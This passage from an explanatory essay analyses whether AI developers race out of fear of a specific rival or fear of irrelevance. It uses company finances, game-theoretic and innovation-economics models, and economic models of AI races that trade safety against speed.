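# Why AI Developers Race: Fear of Rivals and Fear of Irrelevance

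## The AI capability race and who takes part in it

The AI capability race is the competition among companies, and among governments, to build more capable general-purpose AI sooner. General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, while an older program might only play chess or read medical scans. Calling the competition a race implies that participants go faster than they would if the others went slower, not just that progress is fast. The term is therefore partly a claim about motives, which are harder to observe than physical investments such as data centres.

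The usual explanation for the race is that each company fears a particular competitor might get ahead. Executives may also hurry because they expect AI to remake their industry and fear having no place in it afterwards, whoever leads. The two motives call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of who the participants are, what they buy and how much they depend on one another.

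### The participants in late 2026

Three companies build the strongest models on sale: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. The most capable models of the day and the companies that build them are called the frontier. The order among the three shifts within months, so the leader has little reason to feel safe. In June 2026 Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), put Anthropic first and warned that its lead could be fleeting. Anthropic then had a weak third quarter relative to OpenAI, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which reviews the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. By December OpenAI was in difficulty. Its revenue had stuck at an annual rate of about $50 billion for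 two months after a disappointing model launch, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Landymore (2026) relayed in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, and SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI and its Grok models, run laboratories somewhat behind these three. So do several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish many of their models as "open weights" that anyone may download and run. Open-weight developers put pressure on the leaders without having to overtake them. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* episode that anyone can rent a rack of chips, download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi and sell the service for more than the chips cost. He argued that if a leading laboratory holds back its best model,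 its earnings per unit of computing power stall, because other models become competitive with the ones it does sell.

Most of the computing hardware belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, counts six that are publicly traded: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Amazon and Oracle mainly sell capacity to others, while the other four also supply their own AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity and have only begun to build their own. Dylan Patel estimates that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 goes to those two companies, regardless of who owns the data centres.

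These roles overlap to a degree unusual in any industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its products, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete with it better. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029 from SpaceX, whose own models compete with Claude. Since SpaceX accepted the deal, keeping Anthropic behind is evidently not its overriding aim.

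Governments shape the race from outside and also take part in it. They grant or refuse permits for data centres and power lines, buy AI for their armed forces and decide who may buy chips. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Many officials, especially in Washington, see AI as a contest between the two countries. Companies can use that view to argue for speed, and it gives governments their own reason to race.

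### How money becomes capability

Developers spend money first on compute, the field's word for computing power. A developer, or a hyperscaler on its behalf, orders specialised chips and installs tens of thousands of them in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them. To train a model, the developer uses the chips to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over weeks or months until it predicts text well. The model then learns to carry out tasks through further rounds of trial and reward. Researchers also use a good deal of compute on experiments to find out which methods are worth a full training run.

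More compute tends to produce a better model, but each step up costs more than the last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the returns as "log-linear" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. This means that improvements of equal size require multiplying spending by the same factor each time. A company that raised the share of its compute used for training from 50 to 70 per cent would have 1.4 times as much training compute but only a slightly better model.

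Running the finished model for customers also takes compute, and the profit helps pay for the next model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Its revenue in that period was $16.28 billion. Amodei explained that a company has to both serve customers and train new models, because one that served no customers could not raise the money for next year's compute, and one that kept selling its current model without training another would fall behind and lose its customers.

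AI systems also do a growing share of the research now, writing code, running experiments and helping to design their successors. Mowshowitz reads this, under the phrase "closing the loop", as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. If better AI speeds up the making of better AI, a small lead could grow into a large one. But the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan), suggested to Amodei that few technologies spread as quickly as improvements in AI methods. If so, a lead would shrink. How much a company should fear a rival that is slightly ahead depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

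In the third quarter of 2026, Klein's six hyperscalers were spending roughly a trillion dollars a year on long-lived assets (capital expenditure, or capex), mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. This is a rough measure of the AI race's cost because it covers everything these companies build, including Amazon's warehouses.

### Why the spending comes before the revenue

Amodei said it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a developer has to decide how much compute to order before it knows how many customers it will have. He used Anthropic's finances to illustrate the risk. The company began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Ordering $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption would bankrupt Anthropic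 if revenue reached only $800 billion, if growth slowed to fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late.

Amodei's caution looks sensible in hindsight. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. At that pace, it would grow a little over fourfold in a year. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but still below the rate that Amodei had said would ruin a company that bought for tenfold growth.

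Buying too little capacity is also risky. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a shortage could send customers to competitors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic now has obligations that run for almost two decades, some of which it must pay even if the capacity goes unused. Its customers have made few promises in return, and Kahn notes that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

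Committing early to buy compute makes slowing down more expensive, because a company needs fast-growing sales to honour its contracts, as Anthropic told prospective investors. It also means that a fall in demand need not slow frontier development, at least at first. In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, a company buys its compute in advance, and demand then determines how much of it serves customers. If demand is lower than expected, the company uses the spare chips for research, so it loses money but trains stronger models.

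### Why both companies accelerate

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a simple explanation of how companies can end up in a race that none of them wants. Its basic tool is the best response, the action that serves a participant best given what the others do. In a simplified example, two companies, A and B, can each hold back or accelerate. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. A higher number means a result that the company prefers.

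| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A accelerates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by accelerating, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B accelerates, A still does better by accelerating, because it gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 that joint restraint offered. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, neither company has misjudged anything, and neither can improve its result by changing only its own conduct.

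Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies when all three worked at OpenAI. They assumed that each company prefers coming first to coming second, and second to third, and that safety work takes money and time that the company could have used to move faster. If one company cuts back on safety work to speed up, the others can expect to drop in the ranking, so they cut back too. The companies end up with roughly the same ranking they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems. The argument depends on there being an advantage to being early, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield concede that there may not be one. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if those benefits are large enough, rushing is no longer the best response.

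A best response also doesn't always mean matching the other side. Amodei asked Dwarkesh Patel whether a company would gain much more from a trillion dollars of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if its competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei agreed that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He was weighing the same choice that A faces in the table, but he included the chance that the faster company ruins itself, which the table leaves out.

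### Why the motive matters

The table gives the payoffs but not the reasons for them. The point A gains by accelerating could stand for customers taken from B, a secure place in an industry that AI is about to reorganise, sales to buyers who would pay for a better model whether or not B existed, or a chief executive's relief at not being the only one who held back.

If A and B both hold back but other developers carry on and take their customers, joint restraint might be worth only 1 to each company instead of 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, accelerating is still the best response for both, so an onlooker would see the same behaviour as before. But A and B now prefer racing, at 2 each, to restraint, at 1 each, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement to hold back. The situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty designed for one would fail even if both sides kept their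 word.

A deal with one competitor helps only if that competitor is the reason a developer is racing. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's position in 2026 is that it will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and that such limits must cover the whole industry. That position is equally compatible with worry about OpenAI in particular and worry about being left behind by any developer that did not sign a deal.

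There are four explanations for the race. Under *fear of a rival*, a company fears an identified competitor and would ease off if that competitor did. Under *fear of irrelevance*, it fears that AI will change the industry without it, so one competitor's restraint would bring little relief. "Fear" here includes a calm calculation of losses. Under *customer demand*, companies build because buyers pay, and fear isn't needed to explain it. The demand exists, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found it as conspicuous as the spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Under *herding*, executives copy one another's investments, either because the others may know something or because being wrong together would hurt them less than being wrong alone.

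Anthropic's purchases of compute fit all of these explanations. Its sales have soared, its executives expect a shortage to send customers to competitors, and Amodei describes the amount it buys as comparable to what the biggest players are buying. A company might arrive at that amount by forecasting carefully or by watching its rivals. We can tell the explanations apart only when they predict different conduct, as they do now that OpenAI's sales have stalled. If customer demand alone set the pace, OpenAI would order less compute, although contracts it signed in better months may hide the change for some time.

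## Fear of a rival and fear of irrelevance defined

A company that races out of fear should slow down if the thing it fears goes away. Each fear can therefore be defined by what would end it, without knowing what executives are thinking. Fear of a rival would end if a specific competitor stopped racing, while fear of irrelevance would end if the company were sure of a place in the industry regardless of who led it.

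A developer can have either fear without the other. A cloud company might fear irrelevance because it expects its customers to move to whichever provider runs AI best. If OpenAI closed, those customers could still leave for Anthropic or Google, so the company would keep building. It could slow down if it had long contracts to host whatever models its customers ended up using. A laboratory might instead fear a rival. It could do well in second place, except that one particular competitor would use the lead to take its best customers. Guaranteeing this laboratory a place in the market would change little, since it more or less has one already, and it would slow down only if that competitor did.

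Most companies probably have both fears to some degree. Nobody can run the experiments needed to measure these fears, though events sometimes approximate such experiments, as when a competitor has a setback or a company signs a deal that secures its place in the industry.

Some motives would remain in both experiments. A company seeking profit would keep building models that customers pay for, even if its main competitor were gone and its own place were secure. People who want AI to cure diseases or bring other benefits should welcome a competitor's breakthrough, while anyone driven by either fear would see it as bad news. Personal ambition is harder to separate from fear, because an executive who wants to be the person who built the first superhuman AI will act much like one who fears a rival. The difference should show when the executive leaves, because the ambition leaves too but the company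 is as exposed to its competitors as before.

### An invented example

Suppose a software company is deciding what to do about AI. The figures are invented and leave out what the company spends. If the company leads the shift to AI, it will be worth 500. If it takes part but follows someone else, it will be worth 350. If it stays out, its products will slowly lose their customers and it will be worth 100.

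The *ranking stake* is the difference between leading and following, which is 150. The *participation stake* is the difference between following and staying out, which is 250. Together they equal the difference of 400 between the best and worst outcomes, and participation accounts for 62.5 per cent of it. Guaranteeing the company a follower's place would raise its worst outcome from 100 to 350. The participation stake would then be zero, but the company would still have 150 to gain by leading.

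These proportions depend on second place being worth having. Askell and colleagues note that much of the discussion of AI races assumes a definite endpoint, and they call the case for one speculative. They describe an alternative, a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. If the first company to reach an endpoint took everything, following would be worth no more than staying out. Leading, following and staying out would then be worth 500, 100 and 100, making the ranking stake 400 and the participation stake zero. An executive who expects AI research to speed itself up until a small lead becomes permanent therefore has little reason to fear irrelevance as distinct from losing, while one who expects several companies to share the market for decades has a good deal of reason to fear it.

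### What the next dollar buys

The stakes compare whole outcomes, but a company can spend a little more or a little less, so we can't conclude from them that fear of irrelevance explains 62.5 per cent of the company's spending.

Suppose the company must spend 60 to build anything that customers will accept, and is effectively out if it spends less. At exactly 60, it is sure to follow but has no chance of leading. Each of the next 20 units adds one percentage point to its chance of leading, and further spending adds almost nothing. An extra percentage point of chance at a prize of 150 is worth 1.5, so each of those 20 units returns more than it costs, and the company spends 80.

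Three quarters of this budget pays for entry and one quarter for rank. Once the company has spent enough to enter, each additional dollar goes only toward rank. It therefore spends 80 rather than 79 to improve its chance of finishing first, but it spends anything at all mostly to avoid being left out. Economists would call these the marginal and the average motive, and the two need not match.

The definitions give a third set of figures. If only one other company is in contention for first place and it stops, the software company can lead by spending 60, so it cuts the other 20. If the competitor carries on but the company is guaranteed a follower's place, the company is worth 350 without spending anything. Spending 80 would buy a one-in-five chance of another 150, which is worth only 30, so the company stops spending altogether. Removing fear of the rival therefore cuts spending by 20, and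 removing fear of irrelevance cuts it by 80. These cuts total 100, more than the whole budget of 80, because the last 20 units depend on both motives. They buy rank, but only a company that has already paid for entry can use them. Even with perfect information, then, we couldn't divide this budget into a share for each motive.

Rivals can also change what a dollar buys. If they spend heavily and their models improve, customers may reject a model they would have accepted a year earlier. Suppose this raises the entry level from 60 to 90. The company, still spending 80, falls short and drops out. The units between 60 and 80, which used to buy rank, now go towards entry. Spending another ten would restore a follower's place, which is worth 250 more than staying out, so the company would pay up to 250 for it rather than give up.

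A company that raises its budget right after a competitor does may therefore only be trying to remain a supplier that customers consider, rather than chasing that competitor. The spending this requires would presumably fall again if every company spent less, which matters for any measure meant to reassure companies that fear being left out.

Real entry levels are less clear-cut than this. A model that is too weak to write software may still be good enough to answer customers' emails, so a company can lose its place one market at a time. Much of its spending would then buy both rank and participation.

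### What the economics of innovation adds

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared how much a cheaper way of making an existing product is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. He assumed that only the monopolist could invent in the monopolist's market. If the monopolist earns P with the old process and P′ with the new one, the invention is worth only P′ − P to it, because it gives up its old profit to get the new one. The outside inventor has no old profit to give up. Arrow showed that the invention is always worth more to the outside inventor, a result economists now attribute to the "replacement effect".

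In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed one assumption, letting a newcomer compete with the monopolist for the patent, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that the monopolist must then compare owning the invention with facing a competitor who owns it. The monopolist has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain, so it bids more for the patent to keep the newcomer out of the market. Investing early to stop a competitor from taking a position first is called pre-emption.

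An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose customers buy 20 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs 12 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 16, selling 4 units and earning 16. With a new process that cuts the unit cost to 8, it would charge 14, sell 6 units and earn 36. A newcomer with the new process would have to price just below 12, since the monopolist could otherwise undercut it. The newcomer would sell about 8 units and earn about 32, and the monopolist would earn nothing.

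| Who is considering the invention | Profit with it | Profit without it | Value of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, if nobody else can invent | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Newcomer | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Monopolist, if the newcomer will otherwise get it | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The monopolist's present profit of 16 accounts for the whole difference between its two rows. That profit is a reason not to invent while nobody else can, but the monopolist risks losing it once somebody else can. This partly explains how a company with a large old business can be slow to adopt a technology and then suddenly become frantic about it, without changing its estimate of what the technology is worth.

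Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on strong assumptions, few of which hold in AI. The highest bidder must be certain to win the patent, the patent must give complete protection, and there must be no other way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that they had also assumed nobody could sell a patent after winning it. If companies can trade patents, he argued, the more efficient developer always wins and pre-emption never occurs. AI companies routinely trade access to one another's models and data centres, so a company that fears being shut out may be able to buy its way in for less than it would cost to race.

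Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 with a model in which spending on research raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. According to Gilbert, she found that the monopolist invests less than its challenger if the invention is good enough to make the old technology uncompetitive. For smaller improvements, either may invest more. The case in the table roughly illustrates why uncertainty matters. If the monopolist thinks the newcomer has an even chance of succeeding, it values the invention at 28, halfway between 20 and 36, which is less than the newcomer's 32. An established company's urgency therefore depends a lot on how likely it thinks somebody else is to succeed.

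Gilbert also cautions that Arrow's conclusion doesn't carry over directly to new products, and most AI systems are new products. A monopolist that adds a new product can often keep selling the old one, charge different customers different prices, and earn more than a newcomer could from the new product alone.

### Where the economists' terms fit

Later economists named the two comparisons that the monopolist makes. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, argued that the outcome of technological competition between companies, or between countries, depends on a "profit incentive" and a "competitive threat". Delbono and Lambertini (2017), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, defined the profit incentive as the winner's profit minus the company's current profit, and the competitive threat as the winner's profit minus the loser's. In their model, a company does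 more research when either difference grows. They matched the two terms with the "stand-alone incentive" and the "incentive to pre-empt" used by Katz and Shapiro (1987) in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*.

To compare these terms with the two fears, suppose that the software company in the earlier example is worth 300 today.

| Economists' term | Comparison | In the example | Nearest motive |
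|---|---|---|---|
| Profit incentive, or stand-alone incentive | Winning and today | 500 − 300 = 200 | Hope of profit |
| Competitive threat, or incentive to pre-empt, if the loser can follow | Winning and losing | 500 − 350 = 150 | Fear of a rival |
| The same, if the loser is shut out | Winning and losing | 500 − 100 = 400 | Both fears together |
| None | Following and staying out | 350 − 100 = 250 | Fear of irrelevance |

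The profit incentive isn't a fear, since it is the gain over a present that would otherwise continue. The competitive threat corresponds fairly well to fear of a rival, as long as the loser still has a business as a follower. But the comparison behind fear of irrelevance has no name in this literature because of how economists set up a patent race. In Delbono and Lambertini's model, every company except the winner goes on producing at the old cost, so the losers get nothing for what they spent on research. In AI, a company that spends enough to come second or third has a product to sell, which it wouldn't have if it had spent nothing.

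The same gap can appear in models of AI races between two companies, such as Fudenberg and Koh's recent work, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites. If such a model has only a winner and a loser, it doesn't distinguish the loser's fear of the winner from its fear of having no business left.

The competitive threat also differs from fear of a rival because it doesn't depend on who the newcomer is. The monopolist's figure would be 36 whether it had watched one competitor for years or merely felt sure that some start-up would appear. Economists measure how much a company would lose, but the two fears differ in what would have to happen for the company to stop worrying about that loss.

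Katz and Shapiro studied what happens when licensing or imitation lets a company benefit from a competitor's invention. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but major ones only if imitation is difficult. Suppose followers in the software example could copy most of the leader's work, so that following was worth 450. The ranking stake would fall from 150 to 50, and the participation stake would rise from 250 to 350. Yet the company might spend less on both, because copying would also make entry cheap. A large participation stake leads to heavy spending only when entry is expensive.

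Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, comes closest to the idea of a secure place. He argues that companies innovate when they can gain or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better, and that a company that will sell plenty anyway has "muted incentives" to innovate. The word "protect" covers most of what fear of irrelevance means for an established company. It fits a new laboratory less well, because a laboratory with hardly any sales to protect may still fear that it will never have a place.

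### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had not released widely. It was therefore familiar with the technology, but now another company had put it in front of the public.

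Google's reaction looks like fear of a rival, since there was an obvious rival and Google reacted within weeks. It also fits fear of irrelevance, because OpenAI had shown that people would ask a chatbot the questions they used to type into a search engine. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, an analyst's review from mid-2025, still classed chatbots as disruptive to Google's search business. It described Google's search advertising as a nearly perfect business model, which leaves "nowhere to go but down". If OpenAI had shut down in January 2023, Google would still have known that people would use chatbots this way, and plenty of engineers could have built another one. Google would probably have slowed somewhat, but it's hard to believe it would have gone back to its old plans.

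Microsoft's case supports the same conclusion. Microsoft had little search revenue to lose, so the replacement effect hardly applied to it, and Stratechery argued in January 2023 that it was well worth risking Bing's business model for a chance at a much larger share of the market. By mid-2025 Bing seemed to have gained little or no ground. Google kept investing even though Bing had not become much of a threat, which is evidence that fear of Microsoft in particular was not driving the investment. It is much weaker evidence against a fear of OpenAI, which had kept growing.

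Google's products are also consistent with both fears. Google put AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, which Stratechery credits with improving search while maintaining advertising income, at least up to the time of its article. A company trying to stay relevant would do this no matter who had the best chatbot. Google also trained Gemini to compete directly with OpenAI's best models, as a company that cared about rank would. When a rival causes the shift that threatens a company's relevance, a single response can address both fears, and we can't tell from its speed which fear mattered more.

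Apple is a useful comparison because it faced the same rivals with a different business. In Stratechery's account, AI did not immediately threaten Apple's core business, because people use chatbots as apps on their iPhones. Apple was far from having the best models and was deepening a partnership with OpenAI, which Stratechery encouraged. Its place in the market was close to guaranteed, and it hadn't matched the other companies' effort on AI. Apple's trouble getting its own AI features to work may also explain why it lagged, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

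Stratechery's analysis of Meta shows how easily this reasoning becomes circular. It had assumed that AI mostly helped Meta's business by improving its content and advertising. When Mark Zuckerberg began offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, Stratechery took the "seeming speed and desperation" as a sign that AI threatened the business more than it had thought. That may well be right, but if we infer the threat from the spending, we need separate evidence of what Meta stood to lose before we can use the threat to explain the spending.

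### A monopolist with no rival

Arrow's monopolist has neither fear. It has no competitor, and since nobody else can invent, the industry can't change without it. It will adopt a new process only if the extra profit is worth the cost. If such a company raced, it would have to be for profit or from one of the motives unrelated to money.

Few real monopolies are that safe. Arrow considered a company's situation closer to competition than to monopoly if it had a monopoly for the time being but couldn't stop others from entering with their own inventions. Such a company can fear irrelevance without being able to name a rival, because it might have no serious competitor in its present market and still expect somebody to make that market obsolete. Fear of irrelevance does require that outsiders be able to bring about that change.

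### A laboratory founded to have influence

Suppose a group of researchers expects powerful AI to arrive whatever they do. They start a laboratory because they want to influence how it arrives, and they believe that only companies at the frontier will have any influence. They have no existing business to protect, and they value money mainly as a means. Their "place" is a role in making the important decisions.

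The definitions still work if we measure influence instead of revenue. If the founders would close the laboratory once a particular competitor gave up, they fear a rival. If they would close it in exchange for equal influence elsewhere, such as a seat on a regulator with real powers, they fear irrelevance. Their concern is with how AI turns out if they would be content for another laboratory with the same views to have that influence instead, but otherwise some of it is ambition. The founders may not know which is true of them, and they have reason to prefer the more flattering answer.

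This laboratory complicates the claim by Askell and colleagues that motives other than profit, such as wanting to benefit people, will rarely work against responsible development. They assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't find plausible, because they regard it as a worst case for responsible development. But for founders who think that only frontier companies have influence, the entry level is the frontier, which rises whenever a competitor spends more. Their good intentions then give them a reason to keep up. They may take more care over safety than a company interested only in profit and still speed up development just as much.

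### Whether irrelevance is only rivalry in general

A serious objection to this distinction is that technologies don't take over industries by themselves. If AI leaves a company with no customers, other companies will have taken them, and those companies are its rivals. Fear of irrelevance would then just be fear of rivals the company hasn't yet identified.

Fearing that a particular competitor will bring the shift is different from fearing that someone will, even though, as the objection says, somebody has to bring it. The difference affects what a company does when one competitor drops out. Suppose each developer has an independent 50 per cent chance of transforming an industry. With only one developer, its withdrawal cuts the danger from 50 per cent to zero. With two, one withdrawal cuts it from 75 to 50 per cent. With five, one withdrawal cuts it only from about 97 to 94 per cent, and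 a company outside the group would hardly notice. Real developers' chances aren't independent, since they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. A single withdrawal therefore matters even less, because if one developer can do it, the others probably can too.

The objection also doesn't account for how a company can lose its fear of irrelevance while all its rivals continue at full speed, if it gets a contract, a partnership or a product those rivals all depend on. The same contract wouldn't satisfy a company that cares who comes first.

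Still, this answer makes the distinction one of degree, because the two fears merge as the number of companies able to bring about the shift falls towards one. A company that would relax if three named competitors all stopped is somewhere in between, and its label is partly a matter of taste. A halt that covered every capable developer would end both fears. And because rivals' spending determines how much a company must spend to compete, fear of irrelevance always depends partly on what rivals do, even when no single rival matters much.

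The answer also implies that the balance between the fears can change while the companies stay the same. In December 2022, Google could see one company with a chatbot that millions of people wanted, so fearing OpenAI was nearly the same as fearing the shift. By late 2026, so many companies could bring about the shift that a company afraid of being left behind would feel little relief if any one of them withdrew.

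## How racing against a particular rival works

A company that fears one particular competitor has to consider how that competitor will respond to its actions. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mainly through models of patent races, in which only the winner earns anything. In some of these models both companies hurry, but in others the follower gives up at once and the leader takes its time.

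### Why a follower may give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, started with a race that is profitable for one company but not for two. Each company's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has already spent on research. Neither can work faster than the other, but one starts slightly earlier. If both continue, the early starter will be the first to gain enough experience to stay in even against competition. The other would then have to quit and lose the money it had spent. It can foresee this, so it drops out at the beginning, however small the head start.

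The follower could still have won by luck if it had stayed, but it could never have become the favourite, and in these models followers quit without a chance of doing so. A race with two stages can give them that chance, because a follower may happen to finish the first stage before the leader. The old leader may then quit instead. Fudenberg and colleagues called this overtaking "leapfrogging".

Leapfrogging can also happen when companies learn of each other's progress late. In another version of the model, a company can take one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees the other's choice only afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 5, a double step costs 12, and the patent is two steps away. A company on its own would take single steps and spend 10 over two periods. Two level companies would both take the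 double step and finish in one period, spending 24 between them, and each would have an even chance of winning the patent. If one company is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader goes back to single steps. A company just one step behind sometimes drops out and sometimes takes a double step to try to catch up.

In a race against a particular rival, each company hurries because of the other, but only until one is clearly beaten. A more valuable patent doesn't change that, although it makes evenly placed companies compete hard over a longer stretch of the race.

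In 1985, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a race in which companies could choose any level of effort. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added chance and showed that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where both companies step up their research if the follower catches up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), the follower is more likely than the leader to choose a risky line of research, presumably because a safe one would leave it behind.

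People's behavior doesn't match this theory very closely. In *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo 2002), volunteers played the Harris and Vickers race. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. AI companies have even less reason to give up, since second place can be profitable.

### When a company can gain speed by cutting safety

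In a patent race, hurrying costs only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which hurrying can also cause a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 1, a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

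Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its chance of success falls to the same level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose at most that much safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster if *e* = 1 and a 40 per cent chance if *e* = 0.5.

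If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving enmity cuts the two-team risk to 42 per cent. Surprisingly, the two-team risk at maximum enmity would also fall, from 67 to 50 per cent, if neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, because a team couldn't find out that a competitor was close behind.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that enmity may reflect a strong first-mover advantage rather than ill will. They also show that enmity effectively falls if every team promises to give away part of its winnings. It therefore resembles the ranking stake. But the teams in their model dislike every competitor's victory equally, and a losing team gets the same payoff whether it comes second or last, so nothing in the model corresponds to fear of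 irrelevance.

The number of competitors also matters in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.) When the same resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

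*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry contributes to racing. In its illustrative scenario, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule that would be best for them jointly, they would take 69 months. The laboratories hurry because they prefer earlier profits, because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and because they are competing for a commercial prize. On average, this competition explains 65 per cent of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent risk.

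These percentages don't measure what drives real companies. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest high enough to make them do so. The laboratories' payoffs don't include sales to customers, so if demand makes real laboratories hurry, this method would attribute the effect of demand to the contest. Gan's contest also rewards arriving before anyone else, so it doesn't measure fear of one particular rival.

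### Two companies that share the risk of disaster

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with Andrew Koh in September 2026. In their model, two companies each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A company's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Below the threshold there is no danger. If the more capable company goes above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

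Until then, company *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival. The parameter α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both companies gain if they advance together. The discount rate, *r*, measures the companies' impatience.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of plans in which each company's plan is a best response to the other's. Under the racing plan, both companies always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. Once they are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed *g*. In a patent race, by contrast, the company that is behind gives up instead of trying to catch up.

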